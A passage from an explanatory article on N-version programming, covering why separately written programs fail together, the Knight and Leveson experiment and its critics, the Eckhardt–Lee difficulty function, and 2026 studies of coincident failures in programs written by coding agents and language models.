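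Neither mistake came from the specification. Both also went undetected in the acceptance tests, which is unsurprising because they caused failures so rarely. A program that fails on 231 inputs in a million has a 95% chance of passing 200 random tests. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) describes maps of the inputs on which some of these programs failed. The failing inputs formed solid regions, with no correctly handled inputs inside, but the regions differed enormously in size. Test points 0.2 units apart were enough to show the shape of one region, while another required a spacing of 0.000001.

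Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the faults more fully in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* and found two kinds of coincident failure. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases, mistakes that looked quite different, some of them in unrelated parts of the programs, caused failures on the same inputs.

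Special cases can make programs with unrelated faults fail on the same input. Suppose the manager's file contains a ward with no admissions. One program crashes when it divides the total nights by the number of stays, which is zero. Another has correct code for the average but crashes before reaching it, when it looks for the first admission date in an empty list. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that small changes in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent such failures. Eckhardt and Lee had already published a probability model in 1985 of how coincident failures arise when some inputs are harder than others.

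The launch interceptor problem may also exaggerate the effect. Bishop notes that its many "or" operations can hide errors. If a program wrongly calculates one condition as false, the combined result is still right as long as another condition is true. Suppose two programs each make such an internal error on one input in 100, independently, and the other conditions expose errors on one input in ten, the same inputs for both programs. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If these failures were independent, both programs would fail on one input in a million, but they actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 100,000. According to Bishop, this masking could raise coincident failures in the launch interceptor programs by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, which makes the task something of a worst case.

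### The dispute with Avizienis and his former students

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the method, did not accept that the experiment had tested it. He and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that better-run projects would give different results. After nearly five years of such criticism, Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

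The main complaint was about the development process, which Avizienis called "casual". He said it lacked the formal rules that his group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), used to isolate teams and control their communication. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method Avizienis had published, with the same rules on isolation and communication. Some of their programmers were also 3,000 miles apart. The programs were not poor either. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one of Kelly's experiments, though Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs.

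Avizienis and Lyu also thought the task was too small to allow much diversity, because its specification was six pages long and theirs was 64. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer specification prescribed algorithms and even intermediate results, which left programmers less room to differ.

Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for software that lives depend on. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure would be inadequate for such software, but said that the students had already tested their programs and that the 200 inputs only screened out unsuitable ones. More tests would certainly have removed some faults, because even the worst version had about one chance in seven of passing all 200. It is less clear that they would have removed the shared faults. Knight and Leveson cite Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely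 to find the faults that caused coincident failures. They suggest that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

Joseph's objection to the voting rule matters more to someone who only wants to check a result. Knight and Leveson counted a system as failed whenever a majority of its versions failed, even if the wrong outputs differed. Joseph argued that the system gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that must keep running has failed if it produces nothing, and that otherwise any program could become perfectly reliable by always stopping. That is a good answer for an aircraft, but the manager only needs to be warned when the versions disagree.

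Critics had suggested voting on each of the 241 values separately instead of on the whole set. Under that rule, two versions can outvote a correct third only if both are wrong about the same value, and their wrong answers then match because each value is either true or false. Knight and Leveson report that the separate vote gave identical results, so the versions that failed together must often have agreed on a wrong value. Two wrong averages would match less often, because an average can take many values.

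Avizienis also objected that the programmers were students working alone on coursework, while UCLA had paid pairs of students to work full-time for a summer. Knight and Leveson replied that all these experiments used students, and saw no reason why being paid or working in summer should change which mistakes students made. One of their participants had more than ten years of professional experience, but that participant's program failed on some of the same inputs as the program of a student with none.

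Knight and Leveson saw no conflict between their results and the critics' best evidence, a UCLA study of six flight-control programs written in six languages. Only one pair was identical among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, but later testing found five more faults, two of them identical. Different faults can also cause coincident failures, as the 1990 analysis showed, and the UCLA group had not reported how often its programs failed together. Knight and Leveson also noted that testing the critics' main complaint required building the same application under different development processes and comparing the coincident failures, which nobody had yet done.

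### Later experiments on a navigation program

NASA sponsored a larger experiment that began in 1985. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues describe how 60 programmers from four universities wrote and certified 20 versions of an aerospace program. The program estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors on the four faces of a pyramid-shaped block, and must recognize failed sensors. The versions went through more than 1,200 acceptance and certification tests before running on over 900,000 further inputs. Kelly took part, and the developers worked much as those at UCLA had. As in 1986, the versions did not fail independently. Up to eight failed on the same input.

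Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, traced the failures to specific misunderstandings. The program finds a bad sensor by comparing the four faces two at a time, which makes six comparisons. Five versions mishandled the case in which four of the six comparisons fail. Some of the programmers had assumed this would never happen. One version marked the whole system as broken, and another did nothing.

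Versions that shared a misunderstanding did not always fail on the same inputs. Two versions both left a value unset after a system failure, and this mistake caused 2,197 failures in one and 41,528 in the other, but never on the same input. Conversely, Walker and Caglayan list 17 pairs of versions whose failures were linked although the underlying mistakes were unrelated. Drawing the versions from different universities did little to reduce coincident failures.

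Estimates of how much a vote of three versions improved on a single version vary widely. Bishop puts the average improvement at a factor of only 4. The failure rates in Knight and Leveson's reply, 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, imply a factor of 30, and a later estimate ranges from 80 to 330. Averages are unreliable here because two of the 20 versions caused nearly 98% of the failures that Walker and Caglayan traced. According to Bishop, between 60% and 80% of trios had no failures at all, depending on the operating mode, while a tenth of trios were at most 20% better than a single version.

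Comparing versions before use looks more promising. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which covers the testing of these programs, estimates that comparing them in pairs could have eliminated about 90% of the faults. Similar faults were harder to catch, but comparing five versions at once could have detected four of the seven.

Some evidence also supports the critics' view that the process matters. Bishop describes a later flight-control experiment in which Lyu used a refined version of the UCLA method. Teams asked an average of 11 questions about the specification, compared with 150 in the NASA experiment. After the first round of acceptance tests, a vote among three versions was about 13 times as reliable as a single version. After the second, 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults. The task was also different, however, so the process may not explain all of the improvement.

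The most favourable result came from Hong Kong. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) describes an experiment in which 34 teams of four undergraduates each wrote the NASA navigation program from a corrected specification. After about 1,200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all the versions on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty versions never failed. The other four produced 57 coincident failures, and no input made more than two versions fail. All 57 involved the same poorly written program, whose programmers had hard-coded some results for a particular test case instead of calculating them.

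Cai and colleagues did not test for independence, but their figures allow a rough check. If the four versions had failed independently at their observed rates, we would expect about 63 coincident failures, close to the actual 57. The individual pairs fit less well. One pair failed together 25 times, compared with an expected 8, and another pair never failed together, compared with an expected 17. So the failures were not independent, but for some pairs the dependence made coincident failures less common.

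They estimate by simple counting that a vote of three is about 15,000 times as reliable as a single version. This is far too high because they divide the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible trios, as if each failure affected only one trio. When two versions fail together, they defeat the vote in all 32 trios that contain both. Correcting for this reduces the factor to about 460, which is still much higher than in the earlier experiments. Most of the gain comes from the many versions with no failures, because a single faulty version can't outvote two correct ones.

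### What Knight and Leveson concluded

Knight and Leveson rejected failure independence only for the one problem they had studied, a narrower conclusion than the dispute suggests. They wrote that they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. Their programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and many faults in large systems arise where components connect.

Knight and Leveson warned that a system with several versions may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, so they advised against relying on N-version programming in life-critical systems until there was more evidence. In their later reply, they limited this advice to systems whose reliability analysis assumes independence. They added that the method would not be their first choice for making software safer, and that almost nobody had compared it with spending the same money on better testing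 or formal proofs. But they did not reject the method, and thought that using more versions might still achieve the required reliability, provided that designers calculate it with a model that allows for coincident failures.

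## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson kept their programmers apart, but the programs still failed together nearly ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that this can happen just because some inputs are harder than others, even if no programmer passes a mistake to another.

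### The difficulty function

Chance affects both which program an author writes and which input that program later receives. Eckhardt and Lee treat writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs a source might produce. The source could be a class of students or a language model with a fixed prompt. The *difficulty function* θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn from the source fails on input x. Suppose three in ten of the programs the manager's language model might write crash when a ward has no admissions, and there are no other failures. Then θ is 0.3 for files with an empty ward and 0 for all other files.

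A random version fails on a random input X with probability

p = E[θ(X)]

where E[ ] stands for the average over inputs, with common inputs counting for more than rare ones.

Now draw two versions separately from the same source. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and neither affects the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²]

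The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so Var(θ) = E[θ²] − p². Therefore

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The first term, p², is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The second term is a variance, which can't be negative, so on average two versions from one source fail together at least as often as independence predicts. They match that prediction only if every input that can occur is equally hard.

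Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time. But both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 for independent coins. A tail on the first coin makes it more likely that both were tossed under the second condition, even though the coins don't influence each other.

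Littlewood and colleagues explain that separately written programs tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others. For a known input, one version's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails. But when the input is unknown, a failure means that it is probably a hard one, so the probability that the other version also fails rises from p to p + Var(θ)/p, where θ is the probability of failure on a particular input and p is the average of θ over all inputs.

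Whether a source's programs fail independently depends on how much the difficulty (the share of programs that fail on an input) varies between inputs, not on how high it is. If 30% of the programs fail on every input, the source is very unreliable, but its programs fail independently. If a source is nearly perfect but its few failures all fall on the same rare inputs, its programs do not fail independently.

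The formula gives an average over all the pairs a source might produce. The two programs in a particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs and so never fail together. Littlewood and colleagues also doubted that anyone could estimate θ for a new project, because doing so would require many separately written programs for the same specification. Language models can now write those programs, but estimating θ still requires knowing the correct output for each input.

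### A worked example

Suppose θ is 0.001 on 99% of inputs and 0.5 on the other 1%. One version fails with probability

p = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599

Two versions both fail with probability

E[θ²] = 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.00250

When three programs vote, the earlier formula 3p² − 2p³ still gives the probability that the vote fails on each input x, with θ(x) in place of p. The vote fails on about 3 in a million easy inputs and on half of the hard ones.

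| Share of inputs that cause failure | With this θ | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 0.599% | 0.599% |
| Both versions of a pair | 0.250% | 0.0036% |
| Majority vote of three | 0.500% | 0.011% |

Both versions fail on the same input about 70 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Hard inputs make up only 1% of all inputs but cause 83% of a single version's failures, so when one version fails, the other also fails with probability 0.42.

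The vote does even worse. It removes almost all failures on the easy inputs, but those failures affected only 0.099% of all inputs to begin with. It doesn't help on the hard inputs, where θ is 0.5.

Eckhardt and Lee give a milder example, in which at most a tenth of a source's versions fail on any given input, and an average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Adding versions still works here, but bringing the failure probability of a vote below one in a billion takes seventeen versions, rather than the five it would take if they failed independently.

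### When voting makes hard inputs worse

If θ is 0.6 on the hard inputs, most versions fail on them, so adding versions makes the majority vote more likely to fail. The probability of failure on those inputs is 0.648 with three versions, 0.683 with five and 0.710 with seven.

The effect is less obvious over all inputs, because the vote still removes failures on the easy ones. The next table keeps θ at 0.001 on 99% of inputs and varies only the difficulty of the remaining 1%.

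| Versions voting | Failures if θ = 0.4 on hard inputs | Failures if θ = 0.5 | Failures if θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.499% | 0.599% | 0.699% |
| 3 | 0.352% | 0.500% | 0.648% |
| 5 | 0.317% | 0.500% | 0.683% |
| 7 | 0.290% | 0.500% | 0.710% |
| Limit with very many | 0% | 0.500% | 1.000% |

In the last column, three versions work best, and a vote of seven does worse than a single program. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting does no harm on average if θ never exceeds 0.5. They thought their example with θ = 0.6, in which voting only did harm, was perhaps highly unlikely. Such a case is easier to imagine with language models, since the same misinterpretation of a task may appear in most of a model's samples.

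When a pair of programs only has to reveal disagreements, adding the second version cannot make the manager more likely to accept a wrong figure, because both versions fail with probability θ², which is never more than θ. At θ = 0.6, a single program fails 60% of the time, and the two fail together 36% of the time.

### Two sources with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions from different sources. Source A might be a language model and source B a colleague, each with its own difficulty function. On a given input x, both versions fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over inputs gives

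P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both sources, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so a mixed pair can be more reliable than it would be if its two programs failed independently.

Suppose both sources have the difficulty function of the worked example, but each finds a different 1% of inputs hard. Then

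P(both fail) = 2 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.98 × 0.001² = 0.000011

If the two sources share no hard inputs, both programs fail on 0.0011% of inputs, less than a third of the 0.0036% expected under independence. If the sources share half of their hard inputs, the figure rises to 0.126%, which is half the rate for two versions from one source but 35 times the rate under independence. The rate matches independence when the sources share one in a hundred of their hard inputs, the overlap expected by chance, and is lower only when they share fewer. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) found this in some pairings of human-written and AI-written programs.

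In the extreme case, for each input, all programs from at least one of the two sources give the right answer. Two programs from different sources then never both fail on the same input, even if every program has faults.

Littlewood and Miller also proved that if two A versions are as reliable together as two B versions, a mixed pair is at least as reliable as either, because (θA − θB)² can't be negative and so θA × θB is never more than the average of θA² and θB². Without equal reliability, a mixed pair can be less reliable than two versions from the better source, even if its versions fail independently. Suppose source B fails half the time on every input. Its difficulty doesn't vary, so the covariance is zero and its versions fail independently of A's. But a mixed pair fails on 0.5 × 0.599%, or about 0.300% of inputs, compared with 0.250% for two versions from A.

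Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing sources for a vote of three. Suppose there are three kinds of difficult file, each making up 5% of all files. One version fails on the first and second kinds, another on the second and third, and the last on the first and third. Each version fails on 10% of files, but the vote fails on 15% because two of the three versions fail on each difficult file. Three identical copies of any one version would fail on only 10%. The different versions are much better for someone who just wants a warning, because one is right and two are wrong on each difficult file, so their outputs differ, whereas identical copies would always agree.

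### Independent samples, shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee's calculation assumes that each version is a separate draw from the source. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, call this the *independent sampling assumption* and consider it unlikely to hold for human teams, which seldom work in complete isolation. A language model given the same prompt in a fresh conversation each time satisfies it by design, because one conversation has no effect on the next. But this doesn't make the failures independent, because Eckhardt and Lee's result already assumes independent sampling.

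Bay and Yearick measured both kinds of dependence in their small Llama model's mathematics answers, using five separate sessions. Each problem corresponds to an input, and each attempt to a version. The correlation between attempts was about 0.0007, practically zero, on any given problem, but 0.40 between two attempts at a randomly chosen problem. For right-or-wrong outcomes, this second correlation equals Var(θ) / [p(1 − p)], which is 0.41 in the worked example. For two larger Llama models, on two collections of mathematics problems, the second correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.61.

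Averaging numerical answers has the same limit. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to questions asking for a rough estimate of a quantity. They split each answer's error into a part common to all of a model's answers to that question and a part that varied from one answer to the next. The varying parts were uncorrelated, as expected for independent samples. But the common part made up about 91% of the variation in error for the median model, and averaging cannot remove it. Combining thirty answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. Without the common part, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. These were fairly small models making estimates with their reasoning modes off, so the exact figures may not apply to programs, but the limit arises in the same way.

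Programs that look different can still share an error. In an example from *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote three programs that work backwards through their data in different ways. All three leave out the final element when counting steps, so they produce the same wrong outputs. According to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), programs from one language model fail in more similar ways on difficult inputs, such as the largest that a problem allows.

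### Where a vote ends up with many samples

Eckhardt and Lee's vote needs a strict majority. Suppose that the manager instead takes the most common output, and that on her file the language model's programs print

- 3 nights with probability 0.45, because they skip unfinished stays
- 12 nights, the right average, with probability 0.35
- 2 nights with probability 0.20, because they count unfinished stays as zero

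Each sampled program has a 35% chance of being right. With more samples, the share of programs printing each number approaches that number's probability, by the law of large numbers. The wrong answer, 3, is more probable than the right one, so it ends up with the most votes. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that whenever some wrong output is more probable than the right one, the probability that the vote returns the right one falls towards zero as the number of samples grows.

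How quickly this happens depends on the lead of the most probable output over the next one, here 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that with K samples, A possible outputs and a lead of γ, the vote returns the most probable output with probability at least

1 − (A − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2)

With three outputs and a lead of 0.10, this bound guarantees 95% once K reaches 738 samples. The bound is conservative, and a normal approximation suggests that a little over 200 samples are enough. With that many, the manager's chance of getting the right answer falls from 35% to about 5%. If the lead were 0.30, the bound would guarantee 95% with 82 samples.

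The same process helps when the right output is the most probable one, even if its probability is below half. The small Llama model's most common answer was right on 45% of Bay and Yearick's problems, but the model was right more than half the time on only 20%.

### What the models leave out

The difficulty function depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose the manager wants to exclude newborn babies but forgets to put this in her description. Every version will include them. On files with newborns, θ is 0 if the versions are judged by her description, but close to 1 for every source if they are judged by what she wanted, so a different language model or a colleague will make the same error. A researcher who judges correctness by the specification leaves such errors out of the calculation completely. Ambiguity is easier to include, because different authors may interpret an unclear passage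 differently. Ron and colleagues traced many of their agents' coincident failures to parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard.

Both models also assume that events during the writing of one version don't affect the other. Salako and Strigini drop this assumption by adding *common influences*, such as a clarification sent to both teams or a shared set of tests. This adds a third term to Littlewood and Miller's formula: the covariance that these influences cause on each input, averaged over all inputs.

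Separately written programs can fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose two programmers ask the same manager how to count same-day visits, and there is a 0.1 chance that she sends them both a wrong answer. If she does, each program independently has a 0.9 chance of failing on a file with same-day visits. Otherwise, neither fails. Each program's overall chance of failing on such a file is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail with probability 0.09² = 0.0081. The actual probability is 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081, which is ten times as high.

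Programmers can have some things in common without breaking the assumption. If two programmers learned from the same textbook and have the same blind spot, θ is high for both on the inputs it affects, and the original formulas already allow for this. Communication can also make the pair of programs more reliable, if it corrects mistakes that both versions would otherwise contain. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 partly because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the discussions between software and system engineers that help to catch errors in the requirements.

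Some common influences, such as shared test cases, are easy to avoid. Knight and Leveson tested each version on its own randomly chosen cases. Salako and Strigini prove that when two versions come from otherwise identical processes, this makes the pair on average at least as reliable as testing both on the same cases.

Finally, neither model distinguishes versions that give the same wrong output from versions that give different wrong outputs. Eckhardt and Lee count both cases as failures, as Knight and Leveson did, but only matching wrong outputs leave the manager without a warning. In her example with three possible averages, a program is wrong with probability 0.65, so two programs are both wrong with probability 0.65² = 0.4225. They give the same wrong average with probability 0.45² + 0.20² = 0.2425. With probability 0.18, one prints 3 and the other prints 2, and she can see that at least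 one of them is wrong.

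## Programs written by language models and coding agents

The difficulty function explains why separate versions fail together, but finding out how often programs written by language models do so requires experiments. In June 2026, Ron and colleagues had coding agents write programs for a single task and ran each one on a million inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, from July 2026, covers about 200,000 programs for 224 tasks but tests each program on about thirty inputs.

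### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the agents the launch interceptor specification word for word, along with the sample inputs and comparison function that the students had received. Each agent combined a language model with a *harness*, the software that lets the model edit files and run programs. They used 23 models across five harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini, Cursor and OpenCode). Each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts.

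Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the required 200 random tests. Another 12 produced no usable program, 5 produced one that crashed immediately, and only 4 failed because of a wrong output. Shape of Code points out that the agents had no chance to correct a rejected program. Cursor succeeded in all 6 attempts, Claude Code in 13 of 15, Codex in 11 of 15, Gemini in 8 of 15 and OpenCode in 10 of 18. The agents did best in Python, with 18 successful attempts out of 23, and worst in Pascal, with 13.

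The oracle was a new reference program in Python, which the researchers had checked with 82 tests. The rule for counting failures was the same as in 1986. Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed, including all 11 from Codex. The worst failed on 10,469 inputs. The versions averaged 387 failures, compared with 702 for the students' versions, but these averages are not directly comparable because Ron and colleagues drew their inputs uniformly, while Knight notes that the radar points in the original experiment followed a different distribution.

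Two or more versions failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. The z statistic is 29.20, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

The actual number is 3.7 times the expected one, whereas for the students it was nearly ten times. This makes the agents' programs look more independent than the students', but the count is misleading because an input counts once whether two versions fail on it or twenty. The published totals fit the following breakdown of the 48 versions:

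- 16 versions failed on the same 419 inputs and on no others.
- 2 versions failed on those 419 inputs and on others as well, for totals of 969 and 10,469.
- 2 versions failed on the same 10 inputs.
- 1 version failed on 435 inputs on which no other version failed.
- 27 versions never failed.

This reconstruction reproduces the reported average, the expected and actual numbers of coincident failures, and the number of pairs with identical failures. Shape of Code counted the coincident failures within each language and found 424 to 426 instead of 419, a difference too small to matter here.

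So on each of the 419 inputs, 18 of the 48 versions failed at once. In the 1986 experiment, no more than eight of the 27 ever did. Averaging over all possible pairs and trios, as in the earlier table for the students' programs, gives a very different picture from the factor of 3.7:

| Failures per million inputs | In the experiment | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 387 | 387 |
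| Both versions of a pair | 57 | 0.10 |
| Majority vote of three | 131 | 0.31 |

Two of the agents' programs failed together more than 500 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, compared with about 36 times for two of the students' programs. Nearly all of this excess comes from a single shared mistake, so the figures could be quite different for another task.

The counting rule also affects the comparison between languages. The actual number of coincident failures was 155 times the expected number within Pascal, 85 times within Rust and 17 times within Python. The ratio for all languages together is much lower because the expected number rises steeply while the actual number hardly changes. The expected number rises mainly because there are more pairs of programs, with 78 among the 13 Pascal programs and 1,128 among all 48. The actual number hardly changes because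 the same 419 inputs cause coincident failures in every language. Ron and colleagues attribute the lower ratio to a more varied group of programs, but it is not evidence that mixing languages made the failures more independent.

Of the 761 pairs of versions in different languages, 615 include a version that never failed, so their failures cannot overlap. In 81 of the remaining 146 pairs, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Using a different harness made little difference. Among pairs in which both versions failed at least once, the failures were identical in 34 of 52 pairs from the same harness and 87 of 158 pairs from different harnesses.

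### A mistake about circles

The 18 versions share a mistake in two of the 15 conditions. Condition 9 is met if any three points, a given number of places apart in the list, do not fit inside a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 adds a similar check with a second radius. A correct program must find the *minimum enclosing circle*, the smallest circle that contains all three points, and compare its radius with the given one. The faulty programs instead calculated the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three points.

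The circumcircle of a triangle is also the smallest circle containing its three corners if no angle is larger than 90 degrees. If one angle is larger, the longest side is the diameter of the smallest circle and the third corner lies inside it. For example, the points (−4, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 1) fit in a circle of radius 4 around (0, 0), but their circumcircle has its centre at (0, −7.5) and a radius of 8.5. A program that uses the circumcircle therefore reports that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 5, although they do.

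There were only 419 failures in a million, even though flat triangles are common among random points, because condition 9 is true as soon as any set of three points doesn't fit. The mistake therefore changes the result only if every set fits and the program wrongly rejects at least one. A long list usually contains a set that doesn't fit, which hides the mistake.

The same masking may explain why none of the eight faulty Rust programs ever failed on condition 2, even though it applies the same test to three neighbouring points. A list of 100 points contains 98 sets of three neighbours, but condition 9 may leave only one set to check if it requires points that are far apart in the list. The Rust programs may well contain the mistake in condition 2 too, but it never affected a result.

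The mistake affects so few inputs that ordinary testing is unlikely to find it. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. Comparing a faulty version with a correct one would take about 2,400 random inputs on average to show a difference. Comparing two faulty versions would probably never reveal the mistake, since both make the same calculation and each affected value can only be true or false.

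### Was the specification to blame?

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this is hard to accept for the circle mistake. The condition in the specification that Knight and Leveson published is that three points can "be contained within or on a circle" of the given radius, not that the circle passes through them. The three points in the example fit inside a circle of radius 5, so they clearly meet this condition. Thirty of the 48 versions did not fail in this way, so the wording was clear enough for most of the agents.

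The condition is better described as hard than ambiguous, although the study's summary uses both words. Knight and Leveson similarly attributed the mistakes their students shared to a poor understanding of geometry and computer arithmetic. The distinction matters because an author can fix ambiguous text by deciding what she means, whereas if the text is clear but the geometry is difficult, she has to foresee the mistake and add a warning or a test with a flat triangle. An author who could foresee such mistakes would have less need of a second program.

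Conditions 3 and 10 are ambiguous. Both depend on whether three points form an angle smaller than π − ε or larger than π + ε, where ε is an input. Two lines that meet at a point form two angles, which add up to 2π, and the specification's glossary allows programmers to use either. In exact arithmetic the choice makes no difference. But programs must compare all numbers to six significant digits, which is a much finer comparison for small numbers than for large ones.

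Suppose ε is 3.14.

- A program that measures the smaller angle gets 0.00159200 and compares it with π − ε, which is 0.00159265. The fifth significant digit differs, so the angle is below the threshold and the condition is true.
- A program that measures the larger angle gets 6.28159331 and compares it with π + ε, which is 6.28159265. To six digits both numbers are 6.28159, so the angle is not above the threshold and the condition is false.

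Both programs follow the specification. The reference program measures the smaller angle, so the study counts the other output as a failure. This is a form of the consistent comparison problem. The supplied comparison function causes it here, although the function is meant to guard against rounding differences.

Ron and colleagues found this difference in programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are probably the two versions that failed together on ten inputs. If so, the ambiguity accounts for 10 of the 429 coincident failures, and the circle mistake accounts for the other 419.

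The ambiguity remained after a careful rewrite of the specification and its use by 27 students, so comparing versions can expose gaps that human readers miss. *Jas* describes the same benefit in a project with five AI-assisted versions of one interactive application. When two versions produced visibly different results, either one of them had a bug or the specification allowed more than one reasonable interpretation. The developer did much of this comparison by hand.

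Some of the remaining faults in the agents' programs were simple mistakes. One program used a wrong formula for the radius of the circumcircle. Another measured the distance from a point to a line segment when the specification required the distance to the whole line. The two distances differ when the nearest point on the line lies outside the segment. Other programs did not check whether a condition applied.

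### What the vote gained

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible trios of the 48 versions and calculated how often a majority vote would fail. Single versions failed 387 times on average, compared with 131 for a vote of three. The vote never failed in 11,844 trios (68%), while 56% of single versions never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

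The breakdown shows where the improvement came from. A vote fails on the 419 shared inputs if at least two of its three versions have the circle mistake. There are 153 ways to choose two of the 18 faulty versions and 30 ways to add a version without the mistake, which makes 4,590 trios. Another 816 trios contain three faulty versions. In total, 5,406 trios fail on 419 inputs each, so the average over all trios is

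5,406 × 419 / 17,296 = 130.96

The study reports 130.99. The small remainder comes from the 46 trios that contain both versions that failed on the same ten inputs. The circle mistake therefore caused nearly every failure that survived the vote.

Voting did little against that mistake. It affects 37.5% of single programs and 31.3% of trios, and would affect 26.6% of votes among five. Using one program in each language would not have helped either. Based on the published pair counts, five Pascal, five Python and eight Rust programs had the mistake. Of the 3,978 possible trios with one program in each language, 1,265 (31.8%) contain at least two faulty programs, slightly more than for trios chosen without regard to language.

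Voting removes any failure that only one version makes, and most of these failures came from one very bad Python program. It failed on 10,050 inputs that caused no failure in any other version. Averaged over 48 versions, that is 209 failures per version, out of a total reduction of 256. Without this program, the average number of failures would have fallen from 173 to 123, a reduction of 29% instead of 66%.

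Outvoting a bad version is useful, but more testing would have achieved the same thing. The bad program had about one chance in eight of passing its 200 acceptance tests and would almost certainly have failed a set of 1,000. A program with only the circle mistake would still have passed 1,000 random tests about two-thirds of the time.

The same figures are more encouraging for someone like the hospital manager, who wants to know whether to trust one program. If her program had the circle mistake and she drew a second program from the other 47, the second would lack the mistake 64% of the time, and the two would then disagree if she ran them on enough inputs. If the second program came from Codex, they would always disagree given enough inputs, because none of the 11 Codex programs had the mistake. But she could not have known in advance that Codex would do best on this task. One program per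 model and language is too few to show whether Codex generally does best, or how often an agent would repeat its mistake in a fresh conversation.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* tested 12 language models in five programming languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust) with three styles of prompt. One prompt simply asked for the program, another told the model to reason step by step, and the third asked for an unconventional solution. The study's strength is its repeated attempts, with each model writing five programs per problem for every combination of language and prompt style. The models answered prompts directly and, unlike agents, could not run or correct their work.

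The problems came from a collection of 1,651 programming-contest tasks. The researchers removed 824 that were too hard for the programs already in the collection, 342 that were too easy, 255 with short solutions, and 6 with more than one valid output. The remaining tasks are moderately difficult for the models, so the results may not carry over to tasks that a model almost always gets right. Each task had ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

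Three basic tests served as an acceptance test, and the 41% of programs that failed any of them were excluded. Another 40% passed every test, and the remaining 19% passed the basic tests but failed at least one other test.

The researchers measured how similarly two programs fail by comparing the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and the other fails F₂, the expected number of shared failures is F₁ × F₂ / T. For example, programs that fail 3 and 4 of ten tests would share 1.2 failures on average. If they share 3, the excess is 1.8, or about 2.4 standard deviations. A score of 0 means the overlap is no larger than chance predicts.

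On the ordinary tests the average score was 2.04, and in 66% of pairs the overlap was too large to be plausibly due to chance. The model mattered most, with pairs from the same model scoring 0.36 higher than pairs from different models. Using the same prompt raised the score by only 0.03. Programming language mattered less than the model but more than the prompt. Two Python programs scored 2.34 on average, and a Python program paired with a Java program scored 1.88. Some combinations of models were much better than others, with average scores ranging from 0.80 for GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.40 for two weak models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

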